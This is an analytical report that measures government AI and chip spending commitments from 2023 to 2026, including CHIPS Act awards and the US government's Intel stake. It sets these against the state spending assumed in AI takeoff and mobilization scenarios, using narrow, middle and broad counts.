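# Government AI spending commitments from 2023 to 2026 compared with mobilization scenarios

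## What counts as a state AI commitment and how to measure one

Since 2023, governments in the United States, China, East Asia, Europe and the Gulf have announced very large sums for artificial intelligence and the chips it runs on. These announcements mix grants, tax breaks, loans, share purchases and money promised by private companies. Over the same years, some forecasters have described scenarios in which a state commits a large share of its national resources to AI, much as the United States did for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Have governments begun to spend on AI at the scale of those scenarios?

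The forecasts are takeoff scenarios, which are models or stories of how AI might quickly go from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a mobilization scenario, a state directs a large share of national resources to AI, usually through a national project that it initiates or controls and that pools computing power from several companies. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) also require that investment in computing reach about the share of US GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak, which they put at 0.4 and 0.8 percent respectively.

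A headline sum can't be compared directly with those percentages. Li and Zanolla's *5 pathways shaping national strategies for AI investment* puts worldwide investment in AI infrastructure from 2010 to 2024 at more than $600 billion, but this total combines public and private investment. Private money can make up most of such a total, since investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 percent of US GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The first step is therefore to work out how much the state itself has put in.

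### The forms of support

A state-linked commitment is any publicly announced sum for AI or AI chips that a government, state fund or state-owned body pays, lends, guarantees or forgoes in tax. The public cost per dollar committed can differ greatly between these forms.

A grant costs the government its full amount, and the public gets little in return if the project fails, but payment terms can limit the loss. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 US law, set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department reimburses companies as they reach agreed milestones, so a firm that abandons its plant halfway does not receive the remaining money.

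Procurement also spends cash, but the government gets a product or service in return. The vendor pays for cost overruns under a fixed-price contract, while the government pays for them under a cost-plus contract.

Tax credits are harder to find in government accounts. The state gives up revenue (economists call this a tax expenditure), and the amount depends on how much companies choose to build. The US credit for chip plants is now 35 percent of qualifying capital expenses, so a company with $10 billion of these costs saves $3.5 billion. If the plant fails, the company bears most of the loss, but the public has already covered 35 percent of the qualifying costs. Most of the lost revenue is never recorded as spending. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), US accounts record a credit as an outlay only where it exceeds the tax owed.

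The gap between the headline figure and the cost is widest for loans. Since 1990, US law has required agencies to record a loan at its subsidy cost, which is the present value of what the government expects to pay out minus what it expects to get back, discounted at Treasury interest rates. If the government lends $1 billion and expects to recover $920 million in present value, the loan costs $80 million. A guarantee works the same way, except that a private bank supplies the cash and the state covers the guaranteed part of the loss only if the borrower defaults. McKinsey's *The CHIPS and Science Act* lists a $75 billion loan and guarantee program for chips, while the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives $6 billion, or 8% of that amount, as the most that Commerce could use to cover the program's cost. The official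 method probably understates the cost of loans somewhat. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) note that private lenders would generally charge more for the same risk.

Equity makes the government a part owner, so it shares in a company's gains as well as its losses, though lenders are repaid first if the company fails. A lender doesn't share in the gains. The Energy Department gave roughly the same amount of cheap credit to Tesla and to Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and the public received nothing extra when Tesla's value later rose. Yet US budget rules make equity look expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* explains that an agency must cover the full price of shares from its appropriation, but only the subsidy cost of a loan. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment agency,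 has used equity less each year since 2022 as its budget tightened. Stakes can also be hard to trace. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) points out that there are no public securities filings for the government's holdings in private companies such as xLight, a chip-equipment start-up.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest public wealth usually for financial return, also buy equity, but they use wealth the state already owns. A purchase initially leaves the public no poorer because the fund swaps cash for shares, but if the shares collapse, the loss falls on national savings. China relies on a related model, the government guidance fund, in which state seed money is meant to attract money from state firms, banks and private investors. RAND researchers find that Chinese direct subsidies, tax breaks and procurement have plateaued or declined since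 about 2022, while the state increasingly acts as investor and coordinator. Counting only budget spending would therefore miss much of what China does.

### From announcement to payment

When a US president promises money for AI, Congress has to appropriate it before anyone can spend it. An appropriation gives an agency legal authority to commit the money. An earlier step, authorization, often only permits a later appropriation and provides no money itself. After Congress appropriates the money, the White House budget office apportions it, releasing it by quarter or by project. The agency then obligates the money by signing a contract or an award, and the money becomes an outlay when the Treasury pays.

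Money can stop at any of these points, and many AI dollars stop at the first. The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI. For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for the office that runs it. Both chambers of Congress rejected that request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate committee's draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for related work across three offices. Until Congress passes a final bill, the department is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on December 11. Wilkinson also reports that about 15 agencies are "committing" more than $5 billion to the mission, but a commitment in this sense has no legal force until someone signs a binding agreement.

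Appropriated money may never be spent. It usually lapses if an agency fails to obligate it in time, and Congress can take it back, as it did in 2025 with $9.4 billion of earlier appropriations at the president's request. An award may also never be finalized. Twelve companies signed preliminary terms for CHIPS Act money covering 18 projects, and as of June 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find no public record of a final award to any of them.

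Even a signed award may take years to be paid out. Completion dates for the chip projects that received final awards run as late as October 2033, and a company that misses its milestones may never receive the full amount. Across the whole federal budget, the White House expects 22 percent of the new spending authority it proposed for 2027 to be spent only in later years. The lag is longer for construction than for the budget as a whole, which includes benefits such as Social Security that are paid almost immediately.

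Obligation is the best single stage at which to count a commitment, because it comes late enough to exclude promises and early enough to include projects still under construction. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found $7.2 billion obligated in their latest batch, against a potential value of $91.8 billion if agencies used every option and order in full. Quoting the larger figure as spending would overstate the amount obligated by a factor of almost 13.

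### Three counts

No single total does justice to all this, so it is better to keep three.

**The narrow count** covers AI-specific public money that a government has already obligated: contracts for AI systems, signed research awards, and public AI computing centers under construction. Where a government publishes no figures for obligations, the count must use its enacted budget instead, which tends to overstate the result.

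**The middle count** adds chip subsidies, tax credits and state equity. It includes chip grants once the parties have signed the final award, tax credits at their estimated cost in revenue, and shareholdings at the price the state paid. It counts loans and guarantees at their subsidy cost, and also includes completed purchases by sovereign wealth funds.

**The broad count** adds up every state-linked headline sum as announced, including loans at their full amount, pledges without a budget and any private money in the announced total. It is an upper limit on what could be called state spending, not an estimate of public cost.

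Keeping face values separate from real costs has good precedent. The OECD's *Quantifying industrial strategies* reports that grants and tax expenditures for industrial policy averaged 1.55 percent of GDP in 2023, and lists loans, guarantees and public venture capital separately, at 0.92 percent. The OECD measures this second group by the amount of financing provided, and warns that these amounts are not directly comparable with grants.

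### Rules for adding up

Annual figures follow the government's payment schedule where one has been published. Otherwise, the total is spread evenly over the stated period. An even spread is crude, since construction spending usually starts slowly and then rises sharply, but it is better than using the multi-year total. The Manhattan and Apollo percentages describe a single peak year, and people regularly compare them with totals that cover five or ten years.

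**Currencies.** This report converts sums at the average market exchange rate for the year of the announcement. Purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, would make Chinese figures much bigger. *Red Ink*, a study of Chinese industrial policy by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, values China's 2019 industrial policy spending at $248 billion by market rates and $407 billion by purchasing power parity. The larger figure may well be fairer for building work and salaries. But an AI program most needs to buy advanced chips and the machines that make them, which trade internationally at something closer to world prices.

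To express spending as a share of GDP, we divide each country's annual AI spending by its GDP for the same year, or by the latest available GDP if the spending is in the future. This largely avoids the currency problem because both figures are in the same currency. The share measures effort but is a poor measure of results, since a small rich state can devote a large share of its economy to AI and still buy fewer chips than one large American company. We therefore report the dollar figure as well. A single year can also be misleading, which is why CSIS's *Red Ink* used three years of data for China.

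**The AI share of chip subsidies.** Governments subsidize chip plants for many reasons, including to supply chips for cars and missiles. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 59 percent of the $30.7 billion in CHIPS Act awards went to projects for leading-edge logic chips, the class that includes AI processors, and about 20 percent to leading-edge memory, which AI servers also need. That is about $18 billion for logic alone, or $24 billion with memory. The middle count uses 59 percent, with 79 percent as a ceiling. Both shares are probably too high, because phone and laptop processors are made on the same production lines. If the middle count still falls short of a mobilization scenario, using a lower, more accurate share would widen the gap.

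**Double counting.** Each public dollar counts once, in the form it finally took. Intel, for example, won CHIPS Act grants of about $7.9 billion for its commercial plants and $3.2 billion for secure military chips, $11.1 billion in all. In August 2025 the government agreed to take shares in return for the $8.9 billion it had not yet paid out. Adding the grants and the stake together gives $20 billion, nearly twice the real amount. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* records $26.7 billion across thirty ownership deals since January 2025. That total includes the Intel stake, so adding it to a tally of grants would count the same money twice. Some of the rest is in critical minerals and doesn't belong in an AI total.

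Reallocating existing funds causes a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) shows that the $1.2 billion for the Genesis office would have come from unspent balances of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Had Congress agreed, the money would have moved to AI from another program, with no new appropriation overall. Such a transfer belongs in a count of AI spending, but only once, and it is not evidence that the state has decided to spend more in total.

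### A worked example

Imagine that the US government announces a $100 billion AI program over ten years. Companies have promised $85 billion of it, and the government is responsible for the other $15 billion. Of the government's share, $5 billion is for research computing centers, and agencies have signed contracts for $2 billion of that. Another $6 billion is in signed grants for chip plants, and $3 billion is in expected tax credits for the same plants. The government has already paid the remaining $1 billion for shares in an AI company. Berg and Ho's figures imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion.

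| Count | What enters | Total | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Signed computing contracts | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.0007% |
| Middle | The above, plus 59% of the chip grants and credits, plus the shares | $8.3 billion | $0.83 billion | 0.003% |
| Broad | The whole announcement | $100 billion | $10 billion | 0.03% |

Spread over its ten years, the broad count of $100 billion comes to about a twelfth of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending as a share of GDP, and the middle count comes to less than a hundredth. Dividing the full $100 billion by one year's GDP gives 0.33 percent, which wrongly suggests that spending is close to the Manhattan peak.

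The assumption about chips matters little, since raising the AI share to 79 percent lifts the middle total only from $8.3 billion to $10.1 billion. Timing matters much more. If the government and its partners spent the entire $100 billion in the first two years, the broad count would rise to $50 billion a year, or 0.16 percent of GDP. The narrow count can change without a new announcement. It rises from $2 billion to $5 billion once agencies sign the remaining $3 billion of computing contracts, possibly years after the commitment was announced.

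## State spending assumed in takeoff scenarios

Takeoff scenarios seldom separate public from private spending. In some, a government takes charge of AI development, but it is unclear who buys the chips. Other forecasts use economic models in which a single investor represents both companies and governments. Readers need to work out how much of the spending is public before comparing any of these sums with a state budget.

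### A national project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo

Berg and Ho come closest to estimating the cost of a state program. They wrote in July 2025, some months after a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project for AI. They use peak spending on the Manhattan Project, 0.4 percent of GDP, and on Apollo, 0.8 percent. Those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. The Apollo figure covers all NASA spending at the time, including work unrelated to the Moon landing.

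They then calculate how large a model the United States could train if it spent $244 billion a year for three years. About 20 percent of the money goes on things other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year for chips. At 2025 prices, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second (FLOP/s). Chips improve by 30 percent a year, so the same budget buys 1.3 times as much in the second year and 1.69 times as much in the third, or 3.99 first-year purchases in all. The project ends up with 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s, which equals about 17 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It runs them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on one model, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. A last factor of 2 comes from using less precise numbers, which the chips process twice as fast:

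0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The projected training run would use almost 6,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which Berg and Ho round up to 10,000. They estimate that it would come about two years ahead of the existing trend. The calculation assumes three years of spending at the peak-year rate, for a total of $732 billion. Compute is proportional to spending, so spending at the Manhattan Project's level would give half as much, or about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

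Much of that money could be private. In a second estimate, Berg and Ho extrapolate Nvidia's sales and find that US companies were already on course to spend a similar amount. They estimate that AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, after depreciation, and that future purchases will average $230 billion a year. A national project that took over most of this hardware would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even if the government only pooled existing clusters, the largest project would have four to five times as much compute, and progress would probably come about a year sooner.

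Berg and Ho don't say who would pay, and they deliberately leave open how far the project would rely on private companies. A government could meet their definition of a national project by spending $244 billion a year of its own money, or by taking control of data centers that Microsoft and Google had paid for.

Berg and Ho find power to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Enough gas plants for the project might cost $8 billion, far less than the chips. But very large plants have usually taken about five years to build, and Berg and Ho are counting on government backing to shorten this.

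They mention several other problems. A war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of chips. Developers need trial runs before they scale up a model a thousandfold, and extra money does little to shorten them. The estimate also leaves out the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices. This last problem matters most for a budget comparison, because a government that added $244 billion a year to a market where companies already spent about that much would bid up the price and get fewer chips than the formula implies.

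### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar year

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects total annual investment in AI to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. His figure for 2027 is about $1 trillion, or roughly 3 percent of US GDP, which he compares with 0.4 percent each for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at their peaks. He also expects that by 2027 or 2028 there will be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a person can.

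Aschenbrenner expects investment to reach seven times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but he expects most of it to come from technology companies, which would pay for it out of revenue and borrowing. His precedents include private booms such as British railways in the 1840s and telecoms in the 1990s. In his scenario, the government gets involved late, when much of the hardware already exists or is on order. He suggests that its relationship with the AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the state might form a joint venture with AI labs and cloud providers. He thinks Congress would have to be involved because trillions of dollars would be at stake, but he doesn't say how much would come from taxpayers and how much from shareholders.

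He may have underestimated how much compute the money would buy. Using newer data, Berg and Ho find that a data center of the size expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he estimated.

### China pools its chips, America waits

In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, China mobilizes first. By 2026 its leaders realize they are falling behind because they lack compute. They nationalize AI research, build a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant, and send it more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips. The zone comes to hold about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as a single top American lab has.

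In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China can stay within months of the leader mostly because it pools two thirds of its advanced AI chips, while American companies divide theirs among many competing projects. The group estimated that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and the United States about 75 percent.

The scenario doesn't give the zone's cost, but a rough estimate is possible. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the world will spend $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026, and a tenth of that is $60 billion. Counting chips gives a similar answer. China's stock grows by 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, at about $20,000 each by Dean's figures. The AI Futures Project thinks export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which brings the total to $48 billion.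 Spending on this scale would be roughly 0.3 percent of China's GDP of around $19 trillion, somewhat less than the Manhattan Project's share. The cost to the state may be lower still, because the scenario doesn't specify whether the government buys the chips or takes over ones that companies have already bought.

The American government spends even less. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts to contract with OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In early 2027 the president considers nationalizing the company but only adds security requirements to its contract. China steals one of OpenBrain's models soon afterwards, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. Officials later draw up a plan to give it the data centers of its rivals under the Defense Production Act, which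 would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. In one of the two endings, the United States does combine its leading projects. None of these steps comes with an appropriation for compute, and OpenBrain's own income is large enough to cover its computing costs from 2026 onward:

| Dean's projections | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI data centers | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
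| Leading company's compute costs | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Leading company's revenue | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |

By 2027 this one company spends about 0.3 percent of US GDP on compute. Dean's separate quarterly figures for that year add up to $120 billion, which would be almost exactly the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The two company rows are less certain than the world total because Dean made them conditional on the very fast progress the scenario describes.

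OpenBrain also needs less compute than Berg and Ho's project would have. It trains its main 2026 model with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, then improves on it during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year with roughly another 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The Apollo-scale run would use three times that total. In AI 2027, the big gains come from AI systems that speed up research, so a state that wanted to be ahead would gain more from controlling the leading company than from outspending it.

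### Ceilings and wake-ups in the economic models

Scenarios such as AI 2027 describe what particular governments do. Economic models of takeoff need only a spending curve, and most don't specify who pays.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when someone could afford a training run large enough to produce transformative AI. It assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra based this ceiling on megaprojects, including the Manhattan Project. According to Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the ceiling is about $200 billion, and Cotra assumes that spending grows by only 3 percent a year after reaching it. At the assumed doubling rate, spending would reach $200 billion in about 2040.

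The precedents for the spending ceiling are public programs, but the buyer in the report could equally be a company. Cotra considered basing the ceiling on what a company might earn from an AI model, but chose national GDP because it offered more historical reference points.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar found that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) expected far less spending than Cotra had assumed. Their median forecast implied that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost only $35 million, and that this figure would double about every eight years. This was clearly too low, since by Dean's estimate OpenAI had already spent about $100 million on training GPT-4 in 2022.

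Davidson replaced Cotra's smooth curve with one that bends. In his model, the size of the largest training run depends on three things multiplied together:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Spending on the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on AI chips and what share of those chips the run uses. Research budgets grow at roughly their recent pace until AI becomes useful enough to trigger a spending wake-up. Davidson sets this wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that businesses could do it profitably within a year if they made it a priority. A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, values those tasks at about $3 trillion a year, which is 6 percent of the roughly $50 trillion that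 workers receive out of a world GDP of $100 trillion.

After the wake-up, resources for hardware research grow by 17 percent a year instead of 4, and resources for software research by 25 percent instead of 20. Global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it nears its maximum. Davidson caps the cost of that run at about 1 percent of world GDP, or $1 trillion, which is five times Cotra's ceiling. He caps hardware research at another 1 percent. The training cap has little effect because most of the simulations reach AGI before they hit it.

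Davidson says only that "relevant actors" wake up, and suggests that AI companies might reinvest their revenue or that impressive demonstrations might attract outside money. He models neither in detail, and his model has no separate government. Yet some of his evidence for how fast spending could grow comes from states, including the wartime expansion of munitions production and the growth of US defense and space research after the Second World War. He in effect applies the pace of past mobilizations to investors in general.

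Private investment may grow that fast without a war. Dean forecasts that world spending on AI data centers will rise from $400 billion to $1 trillion in two years. That is a doubling about every eighteen months, roughly twice the rate Davidson assumes for chips after the wake-up.

Davidson's model also suggests that concentrating chips would have an effect far sooner than raising hardware research budgets. Progress in the model depends on cumulative research spending. If growth in annual budgets rose abruptly from 5 to 17 percent, cumulative spending would take about eight years to start growing by more than 10 percent a year. Davidson thinks a one-off doubling of the budget is plausible, but doubts that the research sector could use so much money well at once. By contrast, he guesses that in 2030 it will still be possible to make the largest training run 10 to 100 times bigger just by giving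 it a larger share of the world's chips. Berg and Ho's pooling estimate supports the same conclusion. In both cases, the government would need authority over chips more than money.

### GATE's all-seeing investor

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, produces by far the largest sums. It has no wake-up threshold and no fixed ceiling on the share of output that can go to AI. A single "social planner" decides how much the whole world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital, choosing both to maximize the present value of all future consumption. The planner knows from the start what automation will be worth, so it invests heavily before AI has produced much. Rising costs are the main limit on this investment, because each expansion of the chip supply is more expensive than the last.

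With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI development, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives an optimum of $25 trillion for 2025, about 24 percent of world output. Investment this large can be optimal because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI after full automation. A $25 trillion investment that brought full automation forward by one year could pay for itself even if AI captured only half of what workers now earn.

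The planner looks a lot like a government with command of the world economy, but the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), uses this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Golub, who reviewed the model, objects that the people who control research spending ignore both the benefits and the harms to everyone else. This is the usual economic case for a subsidy, because companies invest too little in research if they can't capture most of its value, and a state could make up the difference.

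GATE supports that argument less than one might expect. When Potlogea and Ho added a gap between private and social returns, the planner's initial investment barely changed. Adding uncertainty about how many tasks AI will ever automate had a much bigger effect, and the two together cut the total to around 15 percent of world output, still many times what the world invests in AI. To explain the remaining difference, they suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, or may follow the crowd, but they say they can't identify the main cause and that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. GATE's totals are a poor guide to what any state would spend because they estimate what AI investment might be worth to someone who knew that full automation was coming, and governments don't know this.

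### Revisions in 2026

Newer evidence has mostly moved the forecasts toward faster progress. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported calculations by a critic named Crox, who compared the two older models with data from 2020 to 2025 and recent company plans. Crox found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which comes partly from greater willingness to spend, cheaper chips and longer training runs.

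AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved its forecasts earlier, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. Both updates concern when AI will automate coding. If that happens sooner, a government that waits to act until AI progress alarms it will have less time to appropriate money, sign contracts and build anything with it.

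### The scenarios side by side

The US Treasury paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, so the 0.4 and 0.8 percent benchmarks are best compared with the middle count of state commitments, which excludes private money. The trillion-dollar totals in Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 can be compared with private capital expenditure and, at most, with the broad count. Shares in the table are based on a US GDP of $30.5 trillion and a world GDP of about $104 trillion, except where a scenario states its own percentage. The cost of China's zone is the rough estimate given above.

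| Scenario | Payer | Annual sum | Share of GDP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, Manhattan level | Left open: government, companies or both | $122 billion | 0.4% of US | Three years, to end of 2027 |
| Berg and Ho, Apollo level | Left open: government, companies or both | $244 billion | 0.8% of US | Three years, to end of 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | Mostly companies, with a government project by 2027 or 2028 | $1 trillion | About 3% of US | 2027 |
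| AI 2027, China's zone | State-directed, with the split left open | $48–60 billion | About 0.3% of China | 2026 |
| AI 2027, leading US company | The company | $100 billion | 0.3% of US | 2027 |
| AI 2027, all AI data centers | Mostly companies | $1 trillion | About 1% of world | 2027 |
| Cotra | Unspecified | About $200 billion for one training run | 1% of largest economy (ceiling) | About 2040 |
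| Davidson | Unspecified | Up to $1 trillion for one training run | 1% of world (ceiling) | Some years after the wake-up |
| Potlogea and Ho, using GATE | One planner for the whole world | $25 trillion, or about $16 trillion with frictions | 24% of world, or about 15% | 2025 |

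## US chip subsidies and the government's stake in Intel

The main US subsidy for chipmaking, the CHIPS Act, predates the AI boom. Congress passed it in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act gave the Commerce Department $50 billion, with $39 billion for chip plants and their suppliers and $11 billion for research. Congress later reserved $3.5 billion of the plant money for Secure Enclave, a program to make advanced chips for the military and the intelligence agencies. A separate tax credit for chip plants has no overall limit.

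By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Three companies had also received loans totaling $6.8 billion, far below the $75 billion the law allows.

The Commerce Department has spent about $507 million, or 5 percent, of the money Congress provided for chip research. It awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national chip research center, but canceled the award in August 2025, saying that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. Including other cancellations, the department has withdrawn $7.8 billion in research awards.

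### From preliminary terms to payment

Samsung's award is typical. In April 2024 the company and Commerce signed nonbinding preliminary terms for up to $6.4 billion. Commerce then reviewed Samsung's plans in detail, and in December they agreed on a final award of $4.7 billion, about a quarter less. The milestones in a final contract include finishing a building, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production.

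Each milestone has an anticipated completion date and a later due date. A company loses the milestone payment only if it misses the due date. If the company misses the deadline for the whole project, Commerce can demand back money it has already paid.

Four companies hold about four fifths of the grant money. TSMC, Samsung and Micron also receive subsidies in Asia.

| Company | Preliminary terms | Final award | Grant | Loan |
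|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | March 2024 | November 2024 | $7.9 billion | None |
| TSMC | April 2024 | November 2024 | $6.6 billion | Up to about $5 billion |
| Micron | April 2024 | December 2024 | $6.4 billion | None |
| Samsung | April 2024 | December 2024 | $4.7 billion | None |

The Congressional Research Service lists TSMC at $11.6 billion because it combines the loan and the grant, while ThePrint lists them separately. Micron's figure includes $275 million that Commerce added in June 2025.

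That increase came from a renegotiation. In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to repeal the act, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that grants should cover 4 percent or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and both kept their full grants. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or withdrawn.

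By April 2026, the date of the latest official count, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the grants it had awarded. Intel had received its full $7.9 billion, under terms that no other company has. The other companies had received $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of their awards. Eleven companies had completed a total of 24 milestones, and another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind schedule. GAO also lists final awards to Bosch and Powerex, two of the companies that the Congressional Research Service had described as still waiting.

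### How grants became shares

In August 2025, Intel gave the government shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in awards it had not yet received. Of this, $5.7 billion came from its grant for chip plants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. The Commerce Department had already paid the first $2.2 billion of the plant grant.

On August 22 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the government at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake. Price and Liedtke (2025) reported in *Trump’s Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain* that the price was below the market price, which gave the government a paper gain of $1.9 billion from the start.

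None of the $8.9 billion was new money, but the deal changed when Intel got paid and what it had to do first. Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones and agreed to treat its six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six complete immediately, even though Intel doesn't expect to open its Ohio plant until 2030. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim the first $2.2 billion and to share in profits from the projects it had funded.

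In return, the government received Intel shares that carry little control. It has no seat on the company's board and must vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage the company from selling that much of the business.

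The government does not yet hold all of its shares outright. Intel placed the shares tied to its Secure Enclave award in escrow and releases them as it receives cash for that work. Intel's accounts show that it released 13 million shares in the first half of 2026 and that 143 million remained in escrow on June 27. The government then held roughly 290 million shares outright. At $20.47 each, the shares released in that half correspond to about $270 million, less than a tenth of the Secure Enclave award.

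The value of the government's shares has swung widely. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, calculates that the full stake was worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on June 22, 2026, and $24 billion on November 6. International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026) gives a price of $59.70 at midday on December 4, which makes the stake worth about $26 billion, nearly three times what the government paid. Excluding the shares that were still in escrow in June, the stake would be worth about $17 billion.

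Some of that gain came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel recorded a $12.5 billion loss on the escrowed shares because it owed the government stock that had become far more valuable. This pushed the whole company into a loss for the quarter.

The middle count uses the purchase price because the stake's market value swings this much. At market value, state spending on AI would appear to have risen by $52 billion between August 2025 and June 2026, then fallen by $37 billion by November, while the government paid Intel only a small fraction of either sum.

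Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal that gave the government its stake, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The next hearing is on December 10. Intel told investors in August 2025 that the courts, Congress or the administration might void the arrangement.

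### Stakes in other chip suppliers

Commerce has since asked for equity as part of many new awards. It makes awards under two sections of a 2021 defense law, Section 9902 for plants and Section 9906 for research, and the CHIPS Act funds both. The list below omits a company that gave Commerce the right to buy shares when an older award was amended, because GAO withheld the company's name.

| Recipient | Purpose | Federal money | Legal authority | Status |
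|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | Mining, metals and magnets | $277 million grant, $1.3 billion loan | Section 9902 | Final |
| Crucible Metals | Refining critical minerals | $210 million | Section 9902 | Final |
| Vulcan Elements | Magnets | $50 million | Section 9902 | Final |
| SandboxAQ | Using AI to find chipmaking materials | $500 million | Section 9906 | Final |
| I-Pulse | Chips for harsh environments | $250 million | Section 9906 | Final |
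| xLight | Light sources for chipmaking machines | $150 million | Section 9906 | Final |
| Nine quantum computing awards | Quantum computing | About $2 billion | Section 9906 | Preliminary |
| Seven computing suppliers | Memory, packaging, optical links and other parts | Up to $874 million | CHIPS research program | Letters of intent |

The final awards add up to $1.4 billion in grants, much less than Intel's. USA Rare Earth gave the Commerce Department shares worth as much as its grant, plus warrants (rights to buy more shares) worth $302 million in exchange for its loan. The size of the government's stake in most of the other companies isn't public.

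AI is most prominent in the deals that Commerce has yet to complete. In July 2026, NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the program, published *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The deals include up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to put optical connections alongside AI processors and up to $245 million for Kepler to develop AI memory. Commerce would take a minority stake in each of the seven companies. GlobalFoundries had stressed in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it.

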